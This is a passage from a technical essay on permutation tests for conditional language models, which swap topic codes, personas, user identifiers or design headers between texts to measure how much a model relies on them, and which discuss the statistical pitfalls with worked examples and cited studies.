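As expected, knowing that an article is about politics makes "chairman" more likely and "stock" less likely, and hardly affects "but". Losses on off-topic words offset some of the gains, so the average understates how much individual predictions changed. However, the lists are noisy, because "to" and "be" are among the most improved words, and "share" appears as both improved and unchanged in the finance category. The two models being compared were also trained separately, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the category. For the Wall Street Journal text, a topic model assigned each category based on the whole document, including the words to be predicted.

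Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, measured the perplexity of individual words in dialogue models that receive a persona, a few sentences in which a speaker describes themselves. They used 542 dialogues, each with 31 possible replies, and took the contradictory replies that the models ranked first. The words that contradicted the persona had an average perplexity of 106.7, while the corresponding words in the real replies, which fitted the persona, had a perplexity of 280.1. The models therefore favoured the contradictory words by 0.97 nats. For one persona, a blonde girl with short hair, "blonde" had a perplexity of 461.60 in the real reply, and "brown" had 17.25 in a contradictory one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models behave more like plain language models than like models conditioned on a persona.

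That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The models had ranked the contradictory replies first for low perplexity, so the low figures for their words partly result from that selection. The sentences also differed. "Brown" came straight after a question about hair colour, where a colour is easy to predict. A permutation test would keep the sentence with "blonde" fixed and change only the persona. If a donor's persona raised the perplexity of "blonde" from 462 to 2,000, the model would be relying heavily on the persona even though it predicted the word badly.

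More recent work measures the effect of the input on each token directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, subtract a token's log-probability without the persona from its log-probability with it. They count a token as personal if the difference exceeds 1, meaning that the persona multiplies its probability by at least 2.7. (Replacing the missing persona with a donor's turns this into a permutation gap for one token.)

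The measure was tested on 100 short questions and answers that GPT-4o wrote based on personas. GPT-4o also marked the personal words, and human annotators checked them. About 200 of the 800 tokens were personal, which is probably a higher share than in ordinary text, since the answers were short and written to reveal the persona. The measure identified the personal tokens better than asking a language model to pick them out, and much better than looking for words that the answer shared with the persona, which found only 26.5% of them. For instance, one persona preferred headsets to earbuds, and the answer mentioned the kind that "cover my ears", which a search for repeated words would miss.

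Zhang and colleagues argue that a uniform average also hides such tokens during training. Giving them more weight in the training loss improved scores on a personalized writing benchmark by more than 10% on average, so this may help when a model underuses its input. *SteerX* (2025) also measures how much a user's history affects each token, and marks tokens as preference-driven if the effect is above a threshold or in the top few per cent.

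Selecting tokens by the size of their gap is a good way to find where a model uses its input, but the average gap on the selected tokens is not evidence that the model uses it. If the differences were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the largest 3% would still average about 0.23 nats. The tester can avoid this problem by finding the relevant kinds of word in one half of the texts and measuring their gap in the other half, or by naming the tokens in advance. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) names the tokens in advance, using pairs of sentences that differ in a known way. It computes the share of the difference in perplexity that the average "pivotal" token accounts for, then subtracts the median share across all tokens. A result of 1 means that the pivotal tokens account for the whole difference, in the expected direction, and 0 means that they account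 for no more of it than the median token.

The effect of a control input can be spread across many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) repeatedly doubled the context available to three language models, from 2,000 tokens to 64,000. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and a smaller share became harder. A long user history might also affect many tokens, although a sentiment label probably wouldn't. Attributing a small average gap to a few important words therefore requires checking how the effect is distributed across tokens.

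The same dilution can occur across texts. Everyone writes "see you tomorrow" in much the same way, so swapping user identifiers can't change the loss on it by much. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* measures how much the predictions for a text vary with the user, which it calls user entropy. The task was to predict whether a Kindle book review had a low, middling or top rating. For each review, the model made 20 predictions, each with the vector of a different randomly chosen user, and the user entropy is the entropy of those predictions. It is zero if all 20 agree and 0.693 nats if they divide evenly between two ratings.

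Adding user vectors improved accuracy over a model without user information by an average of 0.56 percentage points on the reviews with the lowest user entropy and 19.22 points on those with the highest. Part of the difference may arise because the high-entropy group contains more ambiguous reviews, such as one by a reviewer who liked the story but not its sad ending, and any model has more room to improve on such reviews.

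User entropy doesn't depend on the correct answer, so sorting texts by it avoids the selection problem described above. A tester can split the test set into texts with low and high user entropy and report a gap for each. If 90% of the texts have no gap and the other 10% have a gap of 0.2 nats, the overall gap is 0.02 nats, which doesn't match either group.

### The model reacts in ways unrelated to the text

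A model that depends on random control inputs can still have an average gap of zero. Suppose half the reviews in a corpus are the word "good" and half are the word "bad", and each has a code, A or B, chosen by coin toss. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B.

| Text | Code | Loss with its own code | Loss with the other code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | A | 0.223 | 1.609 | +1.386 |
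| good | B | 1.609 | 0.223 | −1.386 |
| bad | A | 1.609 | 0.223 | −1.386 |
| bad | B | 0.223 | 1.609 | +1.386 |
| Average | | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0 |

Changing the code changes the loss on every text by 1.386 nats, and the changes cancel. To detect the reaction, the tester compares the model's outputs directly, using the KL divergence between its next-token distributions under the two inputs:

$$\text{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, c) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, c')\big)$$

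For codes A and B this is $0.8 \ln 4 - 0.2 \ln 4$, or 0.832 nats. Calculating it requires no extra runs, because the model already computes the full distributions when it scores the matched and shuffled texts.

The divergence can't show whether the reaction is useful. The perfect model of the one-word corpus, where the label does indicate the sentiment, also has a divergence of 0.832 nats between its two labels. The two models differ in their permutation gaps. If a model's probabilities are correct, the texts follow the distribution it predicts from the matched input, so its average divergence over random donors equals its gap. For the perfect model, both are 0.416 nats. The model with random codes has the same average divergence but a gap of zero. An average divergence well above the gap therefore means that the model reacts more strongly to its input than the texts justify.

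*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a related measure, the susceptibility score, as the mutual information between the context given to a language model and the model's answer to a fixed question. The score is zero if the context never changes the answer distribution, and at most the entropy of the answers. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) writes it as the average KL divergence between the answer distribution with a context and the one for the question alone. Neither formula uses the correct answer. For the model with random codes, the score is 0.193 nats out of a possible 0.693.

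Language models react to information that has no bearing on the prediction. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for someone whose gender the sentence left open, such as a mechanic. In some runs, an earlier sentence used "he" or "she" for a different person, such as the mechanic's customer. That pronoun was irrelevant to the mechanic's gender, yet it became the best predictor of the model's choice, ahead of stereotypes about the occupation. In 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, a general tendency such as repeating the earlier pronoun did not fully explain the dependence.

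Kumar and colleagues measured these shifts as the average KL divergence from the answers given without an earlier sentence. The shifts could easily have gone unnoticed in a comparison of losses. If each mechanic's gender in a test set were random and independent of the customer's pronoun, shuffling the earlier sentences would leave the expected loss unchanged.

Overfitting can put a trained model in this state. The model may have learned accidental links between user identifiers and phrases in the training texts, which change its output without helping on new texts. scikit-learn's guide *Permutation feature importance* notes that an older measure for decision trees can rate such inputs highly, and that permutation on unseen data avoids the problem. Computing the gap on both training and held-out texts reveals this kind of overfitting, because the gap is large on the training texts and close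 to zero on the held-out texts.

A misaligned test file also gives a small or zero gap on held-out texts. If the labels slipped down one row when someone assembled the file, the "matched" inputs are already wrong, and shuffling them can't make the pairing much worse. Checking twenty pairs by hand is enough to rule this out.

### Training stopped too early

A model may ignore its control input for a long period of training, then learn to use it. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, studied this with an artificial task and a shuffle test. Each example has a random six-character string, a two-character selector and a four-character target. Every string occurs with $K$ different targets, and the selector determines which is correct. A model that has learned which targets go with each string but ignores the selector can do no better than guess evenly among them, which gives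 a loss of $\log K$ per target, or 3.00 nats when $K$ is 20. Using the selector as well can reduce the loss to zero.

Sahasrabudhe trained Transformers with four layers and about 600,000 parameters. Within a few hundred steps, the loss fell to $\log K$ and stayed there, in many runs for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply to almost zero. For values of $K$ from 3 to 36, the plateau was within a few per cent of $\log K$. During the plateau, the models had learned which targets go with each string but not how to choose among them.

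At each evaluation, Sahasrabudhe measured the permutation gap by shuffling the selectors within one batch. The gap was zero early in the plateau and began to rise before the loss fell. This lead averaged 52% of the time the loss took to fall. In the run described in most detail ($K = 20$), the gap became detectable around step 2,750 and the loss dropped around step 8,700.

Part of this lead comes from the definitions. The gap counted as risen once it exceeded 0.1 nats at three evaluations in a row, whereas the loss had to fall by half, which is 1.5 nats when $K$ is 20. A stricter threshold for the gap would have shortened the lead. But there is other evidence that the model was changing in the meantime. Disabling one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, had almost no effect before the transition but raised the loss by 1.72 nats midway through it.

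The length of the plateau depended on the number of examples and not on $K$. With 10,000 examples the loss took about 1,600 steps to fall whatever the value of $K$, and with 20,000 it took about 3,950. At the midpoint of the wait, the models had solved none of the 200 strings that Sahasrabudhe checked, and later they solved nearly all of them within a short period. Several training choices also mattered:

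- Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the model never learned to use the selector.
- Giving 10% of the examples a wrong target from the same group raised the number of examples needed from 410,000 to 640,000. With 20% wrong, it took 6.55 million. Wrong targets also make the task itself harder, so noise in training may not be the only reason.
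- Two-layer linear networks stayed at $\log K$ with a gap of exactly zero for all 30,000 steps, because they can't combine the string and the selector in the way the task requires.

These results come from a small synthetic task, and most rest on a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its mean. The paper's figures for $K$ = 20 range from 3,200 to 8,700 steps, so the timings are all approximate. The selector is also far more informative than most real control inputs, since it removes all remaining uncertainty about the target, while sentiment labels and user identifiers remove only a little. Nobody has shown that language models learn to use such labels and identifiers in the same sudden way, and Sahasrabudhe describes the connection to language models as an analogy.

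Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a similar sequence in other artificial tasks. In one, a one-layer Transformer reads 16 numbers and outputs the first number, followed by the sums of neighbouring pairs. The model soon learned to copy the first number but made no visible progress on the sums. Its attention was already shifting towards the correct inputs before the loss fell. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau. Gopalani and Hu also saw side effects of the plateau, such as repetitive output, early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo, but that doesn't show that those models were slow to use a particular input.

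At a single checkpoint, a model that will never use its input looks the same as one that hasn't started to. The tester should measure the gap at several saved checkpoints, using the same texts and donors each time. If the gap is rising, further training is worth trying even if the loss has stopped falling. If the gap has been zero throughout, the checkpoints can't show whether more training would help, as the example of the linear networks shows. In that case, it may be better to try a lower learning rate or a different route for the input into the model in the next run.

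## Large gaps caused by combinations the model never saw

A permutation gap can be large because shuffling pairs texts with control inputs that never accompany such texts in the training data. For example, a tester might measure a news model's loss on a football report labelled with the topic code "cookery". If no training article that begins like a match report carries that code, training never corrected the model's predictions for the combination, and the loss is largely arbitrary.

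Two invented models show how much predictions for unseen combinations can differ. With the code "football", both give "bar" a probability of 0.8 after "The goalkeeper tipped the shot over the". With the code "cookery", model A still gives "bar" 0.8, because it relies on the prefix when the subject is obvious. Model B relies on the code, so it gives more probability to words like "bowl" and only 0.01 to "bar". The gap on this word is zero for model A and $\ln(0.8/0.01)$, or 4.38 nats, for model B. The two models predict every real article equally well, so no training example could have favoured one over the other. The code adds no information here for either model, because the prefix already reveals it.

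No one can say which model is right, because "bar" has no true probability in a match report labelled as cookery. The better the prefix predicts the control input, the more of the shuffled pairs are unrealistic, so topic and source codes are especially prone to this problem. Sentiment labels cause less trouble, because "The film was" can begin either a positive or a negative review.

### Why shuffling overrates correlated inputs

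Hooker and Mentch studied the problem in a simulation where they knew how much each input mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon$$

Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version all ten were independent, and in another $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 examples. They then shuffled one feature at a time, ranked the features by how much the error rose, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

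When the features were independent, the linear regressions, forests and neural networks all ranked them in the order of their weights. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the forests and neural networks ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same weight, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger weight. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly. In a variant with smaller weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

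The explanation is extrapolation, which means predicting where there were few or no training examples. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, the training examples lie near the diagonal of a square, and the corners where one feature is high and the other low are empty. Shuffling either feature scatters the test points over the whole square, so much of the measured error comes from the empty corners. A linear regression applies one slope per feature everywhere, which happens to be correct in this simulation. Forests and neural networks are more flexible, and the training data don't constrain their predictions in the corners.

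The forests' errors there were systematic. Hooker and Mentch show this with simpler data in which the outcome depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$. Each tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. A box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training examples, which may be those where both features are low or those where both are high. Shuffling $x_2$ can move a point from one such box to another and change the prediction greatly, so $x_2$ looks important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

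The neural networks' errors were more erratic. A hundred networks trained on this kind of data disagreed much more in the corners than near the diagonal, and this variation also raises the error after shuffling. Since language models are neural networks, disagreement between training runs is probably a useful warning sign for them too. If three runs with different seeds have the same matched loss on a group of texts but very different shuffled losses, much of the gap on those texts probably comes from randomness in training. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence, because models with the same architecture may all extrapolate in the same way.

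### Remedies that avoid impossible data

Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy. The first draws a feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features, which keeps the combinations realistic. The second trains a new model, either without the feature or with its values shuffled in the training data. In their simulation, these methods agreed on the features' ranking for all three kinds of model. All of them also rated $x_1$ and $x_2$ as less important when the two were correlated, because each can partly replace the other. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest also removing or shuffling both features together and retraining.

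Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) develop the first kind of remedy in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They object that free shuffling can create impossible data, such as children who are retired or people who finished high school before they were born. A model's predictions for such people are weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

Their starting point is conditional model reliance, which Fisher and colleagues proposed as an alternative to their original measure. It exchanges a variable only between examples that agree on all the other variables. For a conditional language model, the switched loss becomes

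$$e_{\text{cond}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\text{text}_b \mid \text{prefix}_b,\ \text{control input}_a) \;\big|\; \text{prefix}_a = \text{prefix}_b = \text{prefix}\big]$$

Dividing this loss by the ordinary loss gives how many times larger the loss becomes without the information that only the control input carries.

Examples that agree on everything else may be rare. For numerical variables, Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the variable from the others and exchanging only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the data. If a variable never exceeds 1, adding a large residual to a high prediction can push it above 1. To avoid this, they convert each value to the matching point on a normal distribution, exchange the residuals on that scale, and convert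 back. The new values can't leave the observed range. If the converted variables are jointly normal, the new data also have the same distribution as the original.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation. They calculated from the true formula that, under restricted shuffling, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should each have an importance of 0.1667 when they are independent and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. With their method, the linear regressions and neural networks came very close to 0.0332, while the forests varied more. With free shuffling, the linear regressions and neural networks stayed near 0.1667, and only the forests rose above it.

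Free shuffling gives 0.1667 even for the true formula, which is correct everywhere in the square, so the difference between 0.1667 and 0.0332 is not an extrapolation error. The lower figure measures how much $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known. Only the forests' excess over 0.1667 comes from extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues use the lower figure as the ground truth for both kinds of shuffling, which makes free shuffling look worse than it is for a well-fitted neural network. Their networks also performed better than Hooker and Mentch's, perhaps because they explained about 99% of the variance and so came close to the true formula even in the empty corners.

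Extrapolation was much more serious in their example with Boston house prices. A linear regression with pairwise interactions between variables predicted held-out prices best, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. Freely shuffling a zoning variable raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so after the shuffle the model was much worse than always predicting the average price. Restricted shuffling raised the error by only 0.72. The random forest was much less affected. It was the most robust model here but the least robust in the simulation, so knowing the type of model is evidently not enough to rule out the problem.

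A similar check for a language model is to compare its loss with that of a crude model that uses only word frequencies. If a donor's code makes the loss on a text higher than the crude model's, the language model is probably extrapolating badly. Borgonovo and colleagues also compare the distributions of predictions before and after shuffling, and a long tail of extreme values reveals the same problem. For a permutation ablation, the tester can sort the texts by their rise in loss and read the top twenty alongside their donor codes.

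### What a free shuffle still shows

Despite these objections, any change in loss from scoring a football report under "cookery" shows that this model's predictions depend on the code, even though the pair is impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues themselves cite a proof that the average squared change in a model's predictions under free shuffling is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the variable.

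A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on what the explanation is for. Replacing inputs independently is true to the model, because it shows what the model does with any combination, while respecting the relationships between inputs is true to the data. They give an example where each method works better, one from credit risk and one from biology. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) draws the same distinction for feature importance.

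Researchers disagree about which method to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on input combinations that never occur in the data. For a permutation ablation, a free shuffle seems to be a valid test of whether the model depends on its input, but the size of the gap doesn't show how useful that input is.

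The reply has a further limit, because a model may depend on its input only in combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch's forests depended on the irrelevant feature mostly in the empty corners. A topic model could likewise depend on its topic code only when the code contradicts the article. A free shuffle would then give a large gap, and it would be true that the model depends on the code, but the code would not affect the model's predictions for any real article.

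Restricted shuffling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a model's dependence on its code. If the prefix always reveals the code, no other code is realistic for that prefix, so the restricted gap is zero for both models, even though model B depends on its code. Someone who asks model B to continue a football report in the style of a recipe would notice this dependence. It is therefore best to report both gaps.

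### Shuffling among texts with similar prefixes

When the control input has only a few possible values, a tester can restrict the shuffle without looking for donors:

1. Train a classifier on other texts to predict the control input from the prefix alone.
2. Score each held-out text under every possible value of the control input.
3. Average these losses, weighting each value by the probability that the classifier gives it, and subtract the matched loss.

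In symbols, for $N$ texts with prefixes $b_i$, targets $x_i$ and matched inputs $c_i$,

$$\text{restricted gap} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \sum_c \hat{p}(c \mid b_i)\, \ell(x_i \mid b_i, c) - \ell(x_i \mid b_i, c_i) \Big]$$

This is a version of a weighting method that Fisher and colleagues describe, in which unlikely combinations get little weight and impossible ones get none. "Cookery" gets almost no weight after the opening of a match report. The classifier's input must exclude the words the model has to predict. Otherwise the classifier would give most of the weight to codes that suit those words, and the gap would be too small. Its probabilities also need to be well calibrated, because an overconfident classifier shrinks the gap in the same way.

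This doesn't work for user histories, because almost every user's history is different. The tester can instead turn each prefix into a vector, group texts whose vectors are close together, and choose a derangement within each group. Some texts will have no close neighbour. Leaving them out and reporting their number is better than matching them poorly, though the remaining texts may be less varied than the full test set.

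Restricting the shuffle can exclude most of the data. Suppose a test set has 450 match reports, 450 recipes and 100 articles about footballers' diets. The diet articles have openings that suit either code, and half of them carry each code. On these articles, the wrong code raises the loss of both model A and model B by 0.1 nats per token. On the match reports and recipes, the wrong code has no effect on model A but raises model B's loss by 2 nats per token.

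| | Free shuffle | Restricted shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Articles whose code changes | 500 | 50 |
| Unrealistic pairs among them | 450 | 0 |
| Gap, model A (nats) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Gap, model B (nats) | 0.905 | 0.005 |
| Rise per changed article, model A (nats) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Rise per changed article, model B (nats) | 1.81 | 0.10 |

The restricted shuffle correctly gives the same result for both models, because they treat realistic pairs identically. But it changes the codes of only a tenth as many articles as free shuffling does. If the rise in loss varies equally between articles under both shuffles, the standard error of the average rise is about 3.2 times as large. It would take 10,000 articles to get 500 changed codes again. Scoring every diet article under the other code, as the weighted method does, doubles the number of changed articles to 100. Even so, an effect that was clear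 under free shuffling may no longer be significant. The loss of significance doesn't by itself show that the effect came from unrealistic pairs, because the test has also lost most of its power.

Long prefixes make matching harder. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that shuffling within narrow bins of similar examples avoids most of the extrapolation, but that as more variables define the bins, each bin has to be wider to contain enough examples, and the extrapolation returns. A prefix of several hundred words is an extreme case, so in practice the tester has to match on something coarser, such as subject and style, and accept that some pairs will still be odd.

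The same paper objects that restricted shuffling can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated variables. Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to know. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) notes that restricted shuffling and retraining without the variable both aim to measure what the variable adds to the others. For language models the two match only approximately, because a plausible wrong code can still mislead the model. Even with a perfect model, the gap from restricted shuffling is therefore usually larger than the benefit of having the code.

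### Training a control on shuffled inputs

A tester can also train a second model on data in which the control inputs have been shuffled. This shuffle-trained control has the same number of parameters as the original model and receives the same kinds of input in the same positions, but it can't learn what the inputs mean. Mismatched inputs are common in its training data. If they raise the original model's loss but not the second model's, the rise must depend on something the original learned from correct pairs.

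When the control inputs are user identifiers, the test shuffle moves whole users, but the training shuffle must reassign the identifier of each text independently. If all of Anna's training texts carried Ben's identifier, the model would learn Anna's habits under Ben's name. Flipping every sentiment label before training fails for the same reason, because the model can learn that "negative" means praise.

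Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, trained a control of this kind for a model that completes computer-aided design (CAD) programs. Each program is a short script that draws flat shapes and extends them into a solid part. Its header lists which of five features the part should have: a circular outline, a polygonal outline, a thin shape, a tall shape, or several components. Xiao extracted the features from the scripts automatically and fine-tuned the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 10,000 scripts with their headers.

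The control had the same base model, scripts, settings and random seeds, but every script carried another script's header. By chance, 8.8% to 9.7% of these headers were still correct. Xiao thinks this biased the control towards being sensitive to headers. But if the headers were assigned at random, the model should have learned very little from the correct ones, because a header was no more common on scripts it matched than on others. Xiao also trained a model without headers, and used three seeds for each of the three models.

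The test used 400 held-out scripts. Each model received the first 40% of a script, preceded either by the correct header or by one from another script, and wrote the rest. The original model and the control received the same wrong headers. Xiao then ran the completed programs and scored the resulting solids on adherence, the share of the intended features that a solid has. Adherence leaves out the feature for having several components, because overlapping components often merge into one solid. A program that doesn't run scores zero.

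The differences below are in adherence, which describes what the generated programs do. They are averages over the three seeds, for headers written as an ordinary comment line. They are not permutation gaps, because Xiao did not measure perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts existing programs.

| Model | All programs, correct header | All programs, wrong header | Programs that run, correct header | Programs that run, wrong header |
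|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct headers | 0.523 | 0.325 | 0.836 | 0.510 |
| Shuffle-trained control | 0.343 | 0.340 | 0.628 | 0.621 |

The model trained without headers scored 0.406 on all programs and 0.673 on those that ran.

Among programs that ran, wrong headers lowered the standard model's adherence by 0.326 and the control's by only 0.007. Across all programs, the standard model's adherence fell by 0.124, 0.241 and 0.230 with the three seeds, while the control's changed by no more than 0.016 in either direction. The difference between the two models was highly significant for every seed, and it remained so when Xiao accounted for repeated openings. The 400 scripts had only 298 distinct openings, and 41 scripts shared the same one.

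Wrong headers also made the solids more likely to have the features they named. Among programs that ran, and counting only features the part was not supposed to have, the standard model produced a thin shape 62 percentage points more often when the wrong header specified one. The increase was 49 points for polygons and 41 for tall shapes, but only 2 for circles, which scripts often draw so early that the opening already determines whether they appear. For the control, no feature rose by more than about 5 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong headers, 63.8% of the standard model's programs still ran, compared with 60.3% for the model trained without headers.

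This is good evidence that the standard model's reaction depends on what it learned about headers, but it does not remove the problem of unfamiliar combinations. The standard model was trained only on headers that suited their scripts, so a wrong header still gave it an unfamiliar kind of combination, whereas the control was trained on thousands of mismatches. Xiao acknowledges that the standard model might do worse because it detects a conflict between the header and the opening, without following the header's content. A further test with partly wrong headers did not settle the question, but the movement towards the named features makes conflict alone an unlikely explanation.

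Xiao also qualifies the claim in the title. With wrong headers, the standard model scored 0.325, below the 0.406 of the model that never had headers. But the control, which was trained on shuffled headers, fell below 0.406 by almost the same amount with correct headers (0.063) as with wrong ones (0.066), so its training had made it worse in general. The experiment therefore can't show that the standard model scored below the model without headers because of what it had learned about them. It shows only that this learning is necessary for the difference between correct and wrong headers.

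The control was weaker than Xiao had expected. With one seed it scored below the minimum of 0.30 that Xiao had set in advance, and it passed only because the rule required two seeds out of three. A weak model's score has less room to fall, which might explain why wrong headers didn't hurt it. The control's score of 0.628 on programs that ran counts against this explanation, because it left plenty of room for a drop. But the header affects which programs run, so Xiao treats comparisons within that group as descriptive. The results also come from one small model and one collection of scripts, and the headers describe simple shapes, much less than an engineer would mean by design intent.

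Because the shuffle-trained control scored low, comparing against it overstates the benefit of correct headers. They improved adherence by about 0.18 over the control, but by only 0.117 over the model trained without headers. The bias can also go the other way, as it did with the random context words in Li, Liu and colleagues' translation experiments. A shuffle-trained control is therefore good for finding out why a model reacts to wrong inputs, but a model trained without the input is better for measuring what the input contributes.

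To apply Xiao's design to perplexity, a tester would measure the permutation gap of both models on the same texts with the same donors, then subtract the control model's gap from the original model's for each text. This requires one additional training run per seed. Each of Xiao's runs took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

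## Whether a user identifier carries the person or the topic

When a tester replaces a text's user identifier with another user's, the subject associated with the identifier usually changes along with the person. People write about their own interests and the events of the years when they were active, and they use the slang of their forums. A permutation gap between users can therefore be large even if the model has learned nothing about how any of them writes.

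Suppose 50 users write only about football and 50 only about cookery. Replacing a user's identifier with that of someone who writes on the same subject raises the loss by 0.02 nats per token, while using one from the other subject raises it by 0.32. About half of random donors write on the other subject, so the gap is about 0.17 nats. If the tester uses only donors with the same subject, the gap falls to 0.02. Almost nine tenths of the original gap therefore came from the subject, and a topic label would have helped the model as much for that part.

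Differences in community and period can also be mistaken for differences in personality. The personal senses of "health" that Welch and colleagues found on Reddit, for instance, may only reflect the forums where each user posts. Substituting a donor who stopped posting in 2015 will make a text about the pandemic less likely, whatever the donor's style. There is nothing wrong with a model using such information, since it improves prediction, but it is a mistake to call the improvement personal.

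### Learned identifiers and histories

A new user has no learned identifier until someone fits a vector, or some other set of weights, to that user's texts. One way to do this, described in *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, is to freeze the language model, place a new vector in front of the input, and adjust only that vector to lower the loss on the user's texts. The vector may encode the user's favourite subject, their punctuation, or both, because training captures whatever lowers the loss.

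A history consists of things the user wrote or did earlier, so a model can use one even for a user absent from its training data. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) introduced HaRT, a model that processes a user's social media messages in blocks, updates a vector after each block, and uses that vector to predict the next block. HaRT was trained on about 96,000 users and tested on 2,000 others. The comparison model, GPT-2 trained further on the same messages, processed each message separately. Any advantage of HaRT in perplexity could therefore come from information about the user's recent topics as well as information about the user.

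### Donors of increasing similarity

Romanova and colleagues measured how much of a swap's effect remains as the donor's history becomes more like the user's. Their main task, from the LaMP benchmark for personalized language models, is to assign a news article to one of 15 categories, given six other articles from the same user's history. The frozen language model is Qwen2.5-3B, and the test set has 1,605 articles from 323 users. The results are accuracies rather than losses, but the comparisons work the same way as a permutation gap.

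The random donors came from a derangement of the users. To find similar donors, Romanova and colleagues turned each article into a vector with a text encoder and averaged the six vectors in each history. They measured the similarity of two histories by the cosine between their averages, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. They then chose the assignment of donors $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

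$$\max_{\pi} \sum_u \cos\big(\bar{h}_u, \bar{h}_{\pi(u)}\big), \qquad \pi(u) \neq u \text{ for every user } u$$

where $\bar{h}_u$ is the average vector of user $u$. Each history goes to exactly one other user, so some people don't get their nearest neighbour.

Even the best real donor may be a poor match, so the study also built composite histories out of other people's articles:

1. Rank all articles in other users' histories by their similarity to the target user's average vector, and keep the nearest 400.
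2. Pick the article that brings the average of the chosen articles closest to the target average.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are six articles.

In a label-matched composite, each article must also have the same category as the one it replaces. These histories draw on 5.8 different people on average.

| History given to the model | Similarity to own history | Accuracy | Drop from own history (points) | Difference from a model trained without histories (points) |
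|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 1 | 79.4% | | +2.3 |
| Label-matched composite | 0.941 | 78.4% | 0.9 | +1.3 |
| Composite | 0.948 | 78.2% | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Similar user | 0.900 | 75.8% | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| Random user | 0.834 | 69.2% | 10.1 | −7.9 |
| Hidden | | 74.5% | 4.8 | −2.6 |

Giving the model a random user's history worsens performance by 10.1 points, but the right history improves it by only 2.3 points over a model trained without histories. Most of the 10.1 points therefore comes from the wrong history misleading the model.

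The composites did better than the model trained without histories, so articles from strangers can supply roughly half of what the user's own history contributes. The user's own history had a 0.9-point advantage over the label-matched composite. That would be about 40% of the benefit, but with only three trained models, the true difference may be zero. Any real difference need not come from personal style, because content can still differ at a similarity of 0.94, and six articles by six people may fit together less well than six by one person.

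There is some evidence against that last explanation. Romanova and colleagues built another composite with a similarity of only 0.90, to match the similar users, and it produced the same accuracy as those users, 75.8%. At that level of similarity, it made no visible difference whether the articles came from one person or several. The choice of encoder mattered a little. When they rebuilt the donors with a different encoder, the advantage of the user's own history rose from 3.6 to 4.0 points over a similar user and from 1.2 to 1.7 points over the composite.

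Replacing one or two of the six articles in each history with a random user's articles lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. Replacing three lowered it by 1.7 points, and replacing all six lowered it by 10.1. The articles in a history contain overlapping information, so a tester who replaces only some of them may find almost no effect.

### How much the category labels explain

To isolate the subject, Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles in a history with just the names of their categories. With the user's own labels, accuracy was 76.7%, and with a random user's labels it was 68.0%. The difference of 8.7 points is 86% of the 10.1-point drop for full histories. (The model had never trained on bare labels, so the figure is a rough guide to how much the subject matters, and doesn't mean that the model gets 86% of its information from categories.)

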